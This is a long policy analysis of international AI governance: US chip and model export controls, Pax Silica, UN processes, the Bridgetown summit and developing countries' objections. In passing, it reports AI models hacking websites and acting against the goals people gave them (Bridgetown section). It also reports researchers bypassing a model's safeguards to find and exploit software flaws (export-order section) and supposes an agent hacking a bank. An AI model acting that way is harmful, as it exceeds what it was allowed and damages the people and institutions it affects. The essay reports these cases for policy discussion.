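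In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set terms for chip sales worldwide. The rule, available in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sorts countries into three tiers.

The top tier had 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten of the EU's 27 members. All 18 are rich, and their companies could buy almost without restriction. The bottom tier had Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, and BIS would normally refuse sales to them. All other countries were in the middle tier, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes as running from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia.

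Each middle-tier country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips between 2025 and 2027, and BIS would refuse anything beyond that. The cap was the same regardless of population, so India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same allowance as Switzerland, with nine million. Barbados had it too, but 50,000 chips would have cost about $1.6 billion at 2025 prices, roughly a fifth of its annual GDP. The cap would have held back India and the Gulf states but made no difference to most poor countries.

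The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists several ways around the cap. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards it. A government that aligned its export controls, energy policy and technology security with Washington's could double its cap. A company from the middle tier could apply to buy up to 320,000 chips over two years if it met American security standards, and a trusted company from the top tier could place up to 7% of its worldwide AI capacity in a middle-tier country. Chips approved under these company schemes would not use up the host country's cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). India could therefore have hosted far more than 50,000 chips if most of them belonged to companies that Washington trusted.

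The White House said it wanted to keep advanced AI away from hostile states and to have the world's AI run "on American rails". The second aim explains a cap on chip exports to Switzerland better than the first, although chips can also be smuggled to hostile states through friendly countries.

The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS, in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quotes Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, telling senators that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that "they couldn't necessarily count on us". The European Commission also welcomed the withdrawal. But the regulations stayed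 on the books, unenforced, for another 18 months, while foreign buyers waited for the government to publish a replacement.

### Deals, packages and a club

The Trump administration began by bargaining over access to chips. Capacity's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reports that the administration planned to settle chip access country by country, and that Nvidia and AMD announced large sales to Saudi Arabia within hours, during President Trump's visit to the region. In October 2025 Trump signed trade agreements with Malaysia, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam, partly to secure minerals for AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership*. Despite these agreements, Malaysia and Thailand came under a new licence requirement thirteen months later, and Cambodia was still on the list of embargoed countries.

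The American AI Exports Program offers whole systems instead of single products. Groups of companies led by American firms propose packages of chips, data pipelines, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department selects groups, which become eligible for public financing, preferential export licences and diplomatic help with sales. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) sets out the conditions. In principle, at least 51% of the hardware's value must be American, and the models must come from companies under majority American ownership. No package may include a downloadable model from China. A foreign "national champion" may supply the chips or the model only by special exemption, and only in its home country.

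By July 2026 the department had 78 applications. It has published no clear criteria for choosing among them, beyond a loose idea of the national interest. GPPi expects much of the effort to go to big contested markets such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, and warns that Washington could require countries to buy the rest of the package from American firms to get restricted chips. A poorer country might still benefit, since cheap finance for a working system is hard to find elsewhere, but the US government sets the terms of the sale.

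Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, looks more like an institution. It is a group of governments that cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Seven states initially signed its founding declaration, and 25 governments had signed it by August 2026, while 35 had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Bean defends the group in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but acknowledges that critics call it non-binding and centred on the United States and point out that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

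The opportunity statement supports the critics on the first point. In Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories "aim to", "plan to" and "endeavor to" take steps such as expanding access to compute. They don't promise to supply anything, and the statement creates no vote or complaints procedure. The help offered is small. Focus Taiwan (2026) reports $50 million in American foreign assistance for a customs platform that speeds up trusted shipments.

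### The chip rules since November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule, in force since 19 November, that formally abolished the three tiers. Buyers in about 40 countries already needed licences for advanced chips, as did companies headquartered in the embargoed countries, wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The new rule extends the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers chips sent there more likely than normal to reach unauthorised users. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting one other senior official.

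Singapore was one of the seven founders of Pax Silica and came under the licence requirement less than a year later. American companies that report monthly are exempt in all five countries, so an American cloud company can bring chips into Jakarta without a licence, while an Indonesian telecoms company has to apply for one.

The rule also covers renting, which had let Chinese companies use restricted chips in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies headquartered in embargoed countries. That is about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the requirement can apply after delivery, so the operator of a foreign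 data centre that later takes on such a customer needs American permission for chips it already owns. Commerce may also respond to countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions.

For most developing countries, the present rules are looser than the 2025 ones. Kenya and India are not on the licence list, so an ordinary buyer there faces no cap. But the 2025 rule published caps for the next three years, while Washington can now add a country to the list whenever it decides that the risk has grown.

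### The Emirates and the Congo

| | United Arab Emirates | Democratic Republic of the Congo |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Middle tier, with about 50,000 chips, or 100,000 after a government agreement | Bottom tier, with no allowance even for small orders |
| Buying chips, late 2026 | No licence for government agencies, approved firms and listed American companies | A licence for any advanced AI chip |
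| Renting chips abroad | Outside the new limit | No licence needed up to about 750 H100s |
| Pax Silica | Member | Not among the members named in June 2026 |

In July 2026 BIS moved the Emirates into a group of countries that it generally reserves for close allies. Baker McKenzie reports that BIS cited the Emirates' status as a major defence partner, its part in an American military operation called Epic Fury, its promises on export controls and its commercial ties, but not need.

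Even so, the Emirates, a rich and useful ally, got less than other countries in that group. The Emirati government won excellent terms, but Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains that a private Emirati company must apply for approval before it can receive advanced chips without a licence. G42, the country's leading AI company, and its cloud business Core42 got approval for 270 days, until about April 2027. After that they must become "U.S. companies" or apply like anyone else. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the application process undefined.

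The Democratic Republic of the Congo is on the restricted list because of an American arms embargo, which has more to do with the wars in its east than with AI. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists it with China and Iran, and with Afghanistan, the Central African Republic and Eritrea, which are also among the world's poorest countries. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales of some chips to China and Macau, including Nvidia's H200, which is more advanced than the H100. The change covers only China and Macau, so on paper a company in Shanghai now has a better chance of buying an H200 than a hospital in Kinshasa does.

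The practical option for the Congo is to rent chips. At the training speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 750 H100s would perform 10²⁴ floating-point operations in about fifteen days, enough to train a respectable model in Congolese languages. Few institutions in the country could pay for that, so for now poverty limits them more than the controls do. Despite the Congo's cobalt, the United States has not given it the treatment the Emirates received.

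### The withdrawal of two models

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick gave no basis for the order and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5, the stronger model. Fable 5 was a version that Anthropic had blocked from cybersecurity tasks and released to the public that week.

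According to the public account in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an American company had told officials that researchers could bypass Fable's safeguards and use its hidden abilities to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The article describes the controls as legally novel because Commerce had not previously treated access to a model as an export. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone.

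Two weeks later the department let "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic described them as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the department lifted all the controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the American government and work with it on future releases, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained open only to approved organisations, as The American Conservative's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* reports.

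The direct loss to foreign users was modest. They went without Fable 5 for less than three weeks, and few could have built much on it because it was so new. The order named only two models, so Anthropic's older ones kept working. Americans also lost Fable 5, but only because the company could not check users' nationality. If it had been able to, only foreigners would have lost access. A company that expects another such order therefore has a reason to build that check.

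Losing access to Mythos 5 mattered differently because a model that finds software flaws also helps defenders repair them. American power companies and banks could regain access on 26 June, but a foreign hospital network had no similar route. At the government's request, OpenAI likewise first released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of American companies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

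Foreign governments mostly reacted to the precedent. Kerry (2026), a former acting commerce secretary, quotes the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, calling the cut-off "another wake-up call" in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*. Kerry counts some 46 countries already putting public money into their own AI projects and thinks the order undid much of the export programme's work.

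### The case for acting alone

The United States has a serious security argument for these controls. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS links the November rule to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and shifts in the military balance. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes how chips increasingly reach China through third countries, so a control aimed only at China would fail. Also, if a public model could help attackers break into hospital computer systems, a government that could stop it the same day would protect people everywhere, while an international board might not yet have met.

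This argument supports the limit on renting and, if the reports about the bypass were right, the first days of the June order, but it doesn't explain why a safe package for Kenya must be 51% American. Downloadable models also weaken it, because withholding a model protects little once anyone can download one just as capable. For this reason, the Diffusion Rule exempted any closed model no more powerful than the best one already published.

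States subject to these controls reply that they have no vote, no appeal and no assured supply. They can comment on the November rule for 60 days, but it is already in force. A company can apply for a licence, but the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind these rules, exempts decisions under it from the usual court review of government agencies. A government can complain to the World Trade Organization, as China did over chip controls in 2022, but the United States answers that it alone judges its own security, and the organisation's appeals body has had no members since 2020. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finished its framework for reviewing new models in August 2026 but did not publish it. A foreign health ministry therefore cannot read the criteria that may decide when its hospitals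 get a new model.

The need for speed justifies acting before giving reasons, but not withholding them afterwards. Washington could keep its power to stop a dangerous export at once and still publish its grounds within a month, hear the governments affected and promise notice before it restricts a system that hospitals already use. Anthropic asked for something close to this. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, the company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

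### Chinese models as a way out

A country that dislikes these terms can turn to open-weight models, which it can download and no supplier can switch off. Several Chinese models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi, perform near the frontier and are cheaper to use than American systems. After the June order, Saif Khan, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, predicted that much of the world would come to prefer them "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

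Hardware is the largest obstacle to replacing American models with Chinese ones. A clinic can run a small model on one machine, but a national service needs many advanced chips, and most of those on the market are subject to American rules. The obvious substitute is Huawei's Ascend chip. In May 2025, on the day it withdrew the Diffusion Rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced guidance that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. Buyers who switch to Chinese models may therefore still need American permission for the chips to run them.

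Using a Chinese model has other drawbacks. The user has to find engineers and keep the system secure. Updates will continue only if Chinese companies and Beijing allow them. A country that chooses a Chinese model also cannot get an American package, at least for that part of the system. GPPi expects Washington to press governments to avoid Chinese AI, as it did, with mixed results, for Chinese 5G equipment.

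Even an inferior alternative helps a state bargain. Suppose an American package is worth 10 to a health ministry, a Chinese model run on the ministry's own servers is worth 7, and having neither is worth 2. The ministry will refuse American conditions that reduce the package's value by more than 3. If it can't get chips to run the Chinese model, it will accept conditions that reduce the value by almost 8. Open weights give developing countries a real alternative for everyday uses such as translation, farming advice and office work. They are a much weaker alternative for defence against the newest cyberattacks, where a lag of months matters.

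### Buying as a form of consent

The United States has no general duty to sell its technology to everyone, and setting demanding terms does not force anyone to buy. On this view, a foreign buyer who accepts American terms has consented to them. This is largely right about the United Arab Emirates, which had money, military value and other possible suppliers, and which bargained for its status.

The argument that a country may choose whom it sells to is less convincing when the United States restricts what others sell. Its rules cover chips from Taiwan, and in its Huawei guidance it warned people who had bought nothing from an American company. A defender of the controls can answer that foreign chipmakers accepted conditions when they used American tools, and that BIS presumes Huawei broke those conditions. This answer has some force against the chipmakers, but little against a ministry in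 a third country that never agreed to the conditions and whose alternatives are now worse.

Buyers also consent only to the terms in force on the day of the sale. The November rule attached new duties to chips that foreign companies had already paid for. Members of the nuclear agency accept later decisions in advance, and they help elect the board that makes them. Neither a data-centre owner in Malaysia nor the Malaysian government has a similar say in United States rules.

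The United States has also made no binding commitment to other states on access. Other governments could at least argue that North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear treaty was unlawful, but the signatories of Pax Silica had no clause to cite when the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two models in June. Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026) reports that the American official who runs the initiative had told an audience in India a few months earlier that "we say no to weaponised dependency".

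## The United Nations track and the objections of developing countries

In the UN General Assembly, Barbados has one vote, the same as the United States. This makes the UN attractive to governments that have no say in American rules on chips and models. Since 2024, UN members have set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance. They have not accepted a limit on any AI system, and no state has a duty to fund the help that poorer members want.

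### From an advisory report to Geneva

In September 2024 the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts that Guterres had appointed, recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund for AI. The count mentioned earlier, of seven states taking part in all seven main AI initiatives and more than a hundred in none, comes from the body's final report. All seven initiatives were outside the UN, in forums where a few governments were already drafting rules for AI.

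Governments acted on part of this advice the same month, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact. They committed to creating the panel and the dialogue but were more cautious about money. In the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, they asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" and emphasised investment by companies and philanthropists. Developing countries thus accepted in 2024 that contributions would be voluntary.

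In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for the panel and the dialogue in Resolution 79/325. Members adopted the resolution by consensus, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, IT-Online reports. The dialogue is a meeting and does not make rules. Its tasks, according to the founding text quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, are to discuss cooperation, share good practice and help close digital divides.

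The panel published its first report a week before the dialogue met. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarise its findings in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The report's figures for the American and Chinese shares of large-scale computing power match Epoch AI's. The panel found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. It also found that the divide between countries comes from unequal capacity to influence AI's development as well as from unequal access to it.

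The panel's co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This makes the report easier for rival governments to accept, but also lets each one draw the conclusion it prefers. The Group of 77 told the Geneva meeting that the report confirmed many of its long-standing concerns about concentration.

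The dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States took part at working level. Its speaker, a White House science adviser, stressed adoption and economic growth, while the EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

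The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where they saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, the need to invest in closing divides, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for international cooperation. The summary records the co-chairs' own observations and no state signed it, so a government that disagrees has no commitment to withdraw from.

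The second dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs should work towards common understandings on priority subjects. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) explains that this will be difficult because the wide membership that makes the UN legitimate also makes agreement on substance harder. The co-chairs may also have little time, since the General Assembly has so far authorised only this one further dialogue, although the panel's mandate runs for three years.

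### What the consultation measured

Between January and the Geneva meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, researchers, civil-society groups and individuals. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, meaning the training, funding and equipment that let a country use, test and regulate AI on its own. Most other groups ranked safety first.

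This doesn't prove that governments care more about development than about safety, although commentators often cite it as proof. Respondents chose from a fixed list of themes in Resolution 79/325, selecting those that reflected priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity" (the question is reproduced in the OECD's 2026 submission). They could choose up to four, so nobody had to choose between capacity building and safety.

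Suppose 100 governments answered, and 80 chose capacity building while 75 chose safety. Capacity building would rank first, even though at least 55 governments chose both. The published ranking doesn't show how large the actual gap was.

The wording also invites respondents to name what they want to work on. A ministry that hopes to gain training from the UN has reason to choose capacity building, and an AI safety charity has reason to choose safety, whichever dangers each thinks are larger. Respondents volunteered, so the answers from outside government are not a sample of public opinion in developing countries or anywhere else. The ranking combines all governments, which hides any difference between, for example, Norway and Malawi.

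The result does show which subject governments most often wanted the UN to take up, and an agenda devoted to safety alone would have left it out. More than 500 submissions also included a request to continue the process after July, so the dialogue had supporters before it had produced any results.

### A fund in search of donors

The advisory body proposed its global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". Guterres's report on how to pay for it, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025), sorts countries into five tiers. Countries in tier 0 have weak electricity and internet connections, few experts and usually no national AI strategy. Tier 4 contains the states that develop leading models. To move from tier 0 to tier 1, a country needs a minimum level of computing, data and skills, as well as the ability to adapt models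 that others have trained. Private investors expect too little profit from tier 0 countries, so the report proposes funding this step through aid, philanthropy and the countries' own budgets.

A floor resembles Rawls's duty of assistance more than global redistribution, because it has a target and doesn't limit how far ahead tier 4 may get. But the target rises over time. Guterres's report says that AI skills need constant updating and continuing investment, and a computing centre that meets the minimum today will be obsolete in a few years. A fund that maintained the floor might therefore never finish its work, even if it didn't aim for equality.

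Guterres has set a target of $3 billion. According to the United Nations, he said in New Delhi in February 2026 that this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. This is true of the largest companies, such as Alphabet and Amazon, but $3 billion would be nearly 4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. The target equals about a day and a half of the combined capital spending that five American companies plan for 2026.

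The sum is modest for recipients. If the fund divided $3 billion equally among the Group of 77's 134 members, each would get about $22 million, enough to buy roughly 700 H100 chips at 2025 prices, with nothing left for a building, electricity or staff. A country that instead spent $3 million a year on a testing team could pay for seven years of testing and no chips. An equal division would make little sense, since India and Barbados don't need the same amount, but the example shows how quickly the money would run out.

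Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes several ways to raise or stretch the money:

- Development banks could lend or give alongside the fund.
- Donors could promise future payments, against which the fund would issue bonds and spend at once. The bonds would still depend on donors' promises.
- Creditors could cancel debt if the debtor spent the money on AI capacity. If a country owes $50 million and could have repaid it, this is worth up to $50 million to it. If it was never going to repay, the swap creates a new obligation to spend money it may not have.
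- Grants could depend on results. This protects donors from waste but favours countries that already have enough staff to produce results and document them.

By the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, the fund was still a proposal. The hosts' declaration contains no firm financial commitments and names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The UN has made more progress with a network of institutions that cooperate on AI training and skills. WAM (2026) reports that the network now has 27 centres of excellence in five regions. The centres can share teachers and courses without waiting for the fund, but they can't supply much computing without money.

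### Bridgetown

The summit in Barbados on 23 November followed incidents in which, according to Gill, the UN's technology envoy, AI models had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people gave them. He told Goldberg that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September, compared with about 50 the year before. The organisers chose Barbados partly to widen a debate that usually centres on the countries building the most advanced systems.

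Guterres ended the summit by calling on governments to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists his proposed contents, including common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply them. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants members to develop it within a year.

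A year is short for an international agreement, but this one is feasible because, according to Gill, the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. States would use it to build their own safety systems and compare results. Independent oversight would be harder to achieve, since evaluators need access to companies' models and a voluntary framework can't compel companies to grant it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from the United States or China.

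Participants also proposed that governments, companies and philanthropists pay for regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs. Suppose eight Caribbean states can each afford 100 chips. If they pool them, a university project that would take eight weeks on its own country's chips could finish in one week, and others could use the chips afterwards.

A pool would spread the cost, but its members would have to agree on who uses it first and on what happens if the host country cuts off the others' access. They might also need US permission under the November chip rule, for example if an Indonesian or Brazilian operator imported the chips, or if the pool served many companies from embargoed countries such as the Congo.

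Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados agreed, when asked, that an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the laboratory's models in an emergency. She wants the switch to be a condition of sale.

A kill switch would help if a system that Barbados had bought began to misbehave, though using it would cut off the service. It would not stop a criminal who used the same model from abroad. Liability covers that case better, at least where the victim can trace the attack. Liability also differs morally from aid, because a laboratory that paid for damage would be repairing a harm. Even most critics of redistribution accept that duty, and Barbados would not have to show that it was poor.

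### Two narrower calls

Before Bridgetown, smaller groups of states had issued two statements on frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Norway and Finland launched on 21 September, calls for companies to accept mandatory testing before release and for governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also calls for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds.

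Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. Leaders of 20 states and the European Commission signed it at the launch, including the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. By the eve of the Bridgetown summit, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to figures from Gill in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

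Companies as well as states signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron launched on 9 November. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands and the heads of ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

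The Paris commitments are more specific. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose known risks, be able to shut down their models and help qualified outside experts evaluate them. Signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a common public repository. Policymakers promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders, which is close to what Mottley asked for.

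| | Norway–Finland call | Paris Call | Bridgetown proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has agreed | 32 states and the European Commission | 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders | No state has formally signed |
| What it concerns | Testing before release and a possible new institution | Evaluation, incident warnings and responsibilities of companies | A common framework for managing risk, within a year |
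| Help for poorer states | Access to expertise and trusted evaluation, without a sum | None among the three main commitments | Support to apply the framework, and a proposed fund |
| Who was missing | The United States, China, Britain and France at launch | The United States, China, Google and Meta at launch | No known commitment from the United States or China |

Treaties bind states, not firms, and the Paris Call partly overcomes this problem because the companies made their own promises. But a company's signature on a declaration does not by itself create a legal duty, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that accepting the Call's principles should be a condition of market access. If enough states did this, the Call would become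 much harder to ignore, and developing countries with large markets would matter more to it than their absence from the launch suggests. Sierra Leone's leader attended the Paris meeting but was not among the first signatories.

### Who writes the rules

The Group of 77 objects to arrangements like these when a few states decide their content. In May 2026 it told UN members that an approach that excludes most of the world's population is "neither sustainable nor acceptable". The South Centre, a research body that belongs to developing countries, asks for an equal voice in AI standards, safety methods and evaluation in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

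Excluding developing countries does practical as well as symbolic harm. According to Third World Network, a RAND analysis found that American chatbots received about 93% of visits to the main chatbot websites in August 2025. This figure leaves out some use, including of downloaded models, but safety choices made in the United States still reach most of the world's chatbot users. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN panel, said at Bridgetown that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model could therefore pass a safety test given only in English and still be unsafe in Yoruba.

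Developing countries might also choose different rules. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which treats harm to the environment and to African values as two of its four main kinds of risk. Its drafters were concerned about electronic waste and data centres' water use. The EU's AI Act classifies risks differently, yet other countries often use it as a model.

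The best reply is that only a few governments can regulate frontier developers, and they will act sooner if they don't need 193 signatures. A group containing the developers' home states could agree to share incident reports within weeks, and everyone would benefit. That is a good reason to let a small group start, but a weaker reason to let it decide later which capabilities are too dangerous to export, because that decision also affects the buyers. Both calls remain open for signature, but a state that signs late accepts a text it didn't help to write.

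Countries also need money to use a formal seat. In April, the Group of 77 asked for travel support so that developing countries could attend the Geneva dialogue. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, proposes a trust fund for participation, like the one for the UN's climate panel, in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, written with Finlay (2026). The fund would cost very little compared with chips, and it is hard to find a principled objection to it.

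### Safety and development

The Group of 77 and the South Centre call AI "first and foremost" a development issue, and they fear that rich countries' worries about catastrophe will draw attention and money away from development. They also object to restrictions on technology in the name of safety, because such restrictions could, as critics of chip-based agencies argue, keep the current international order in place.

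Defenders of a safety focus can answer that developing countries have the weakest defences. A ransomware attack on a health ministry destroys some of the gains that development money has paid for, and a catastrophe caused by AI would also harm countries without data centres. This argument is partly persuasive, and the Group of 77 doesn't deny it. In its Geneva statement, the group recognises the importance of safe AI, transparency and human oversight but insists on concrete support so that all countries can put these principles into practice.

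Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, treat capacity as the foundation of safety. They argue that if a regulator in Southeast Asia can't evaluate a model, its failure to detect a problem affects everyone. They also want developing countries to help define catastrophic risks instead of leaving this to rich states and laboratories.

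On this view, paying for a testing institute or an incident response team serves both safety and development, which removes much of the supposed conflict between them, but not all of it. Broadband for a rural clinic is development spending, and by putting patient records online it may make the clinic more vulnerable to cyberattack. A fund that connects clinics should therefore pay for their security too, which leaves less money for connections. A pause in frontier development, if states ever agreed to one, would delay medical gains for people who have few alternatives. Better funding can't resolve that conflict, because whether those people should accept the delay depends on how likely the catastrophe is that the pause is meant to prevent.

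### Data, labour and minerals

The South Centre wants governments to treat training data as a sovereign resource, so that developing countries control the use of their national data and share in the proceeds. The civil-society networks Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance make the broader charge, in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), that the communities contributing minerals, land, energy, water and poorly valued work on AI training neither shape the industry nor benefit from it. The networks want states to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle of environmental law under which all states have duties but those that caused more of a problem, or have greater means, bear more of the burden.

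A defender of the AI companies can reply that the companies pay for labour and minerals, and that copying a text does not take it away from anyone. Much of what developers copied was public, and much of it came from rich countries. State control could also hurt the people it is meant to protect. If a government charged for every recording in a local language, developers might leave that language out of their training data, and its speakers would get worse and less safe models. Local researchers might have to pay too.

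The reply is strongest on published text and weakest on labour. A worker who takes a paid job prefers it to her alternatives, but if those are bad she may accept very little, just as a state with poor alternatives may sign a bad treaty. This is a reason to require decent wages and working conditions, which both the worker's own government and the buyer can do. For hospital records and other unpublished data, a claim to payment or access is reasonable, because a developer needs permission anyway. A general claim on AI profits needs a further argument, such as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's about a common inheritance of knowledge, which also gives people in rich countries a claim.

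The demands are also in tension with each other. The South Centre asks for sovereign control over data and for more open-source AI, and the Group of 77 calls data a strategic asset while asking for improved access to it. These demands are compatible case by case, since a government can protect medical records and still release weather data. But developers of open models in Nairobi or Jakarta need large shared datasets, and each country that closes its own data makes those models harder to build.

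### Help that depends on goodwill

The Group of 77 asked in May for "adequate, predictable and accessible" finance, and the South Centre wants states to mandate the transfer of knowledge and technology. A voluntary fund can't guarantee either, and it could leave approved projects waiting for donors, as the nuclear agency's fund does.

Donor governments can answer that a compulsory fund might attract no members. A voluntary one needs no ratification and could start as soon as someone pays. Compulsory dues also arrive late or not at all, as the nuclear agency has found, and taxpayers in donor countries are entitled to some control over how governments spend their money. The Group of 77 seems to accept much of this. In Geneva it asked members to put voluntary financing options into operation, presumably because it preferred such a fund to none.

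The current arrangement is at least symmetrical, because no state has to pay or comply. If the proposed risk framework became binding, poorer states would have firm duties in exchange for uncertain help, as they do under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They could avoid this by making their duties depend on funding, as the Montreal Protocol partly does, and by asking donors to negotiate the fund's size every few years, as they do for the Protocol's Multilateral Fund. They should ask before the framework becomes binding, while their agreement still gives them leverage.

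### Where these governments disagree

The Group of 77 takes a common position in UN meetings, but its members have acted differently outside them. Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates signed the Norway–Finland call at its launch. They may share the Group's concerns and still want testing before release. Bogantes Zamora also wants developers to pass independent tests against agreed thresholds. The South Centre emphasises room for national policy and regulations that are compatible but not uniform, which would make it easier for a government to require fewer tests.

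Developing countries also disagree about human rights. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the Group of 77's Geneva statement. Uruguay, which delivered that statement, referred to international human rights law when speaking for itself. The group includes both democracies and authoritarian governments, so it can agree on money more easily than on surveillance. Civil-society groups in developing countries often demand more than their governments do. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked for agreed "red lines" against unacceptable uses of AI, including uses that threaten rights and democracy.

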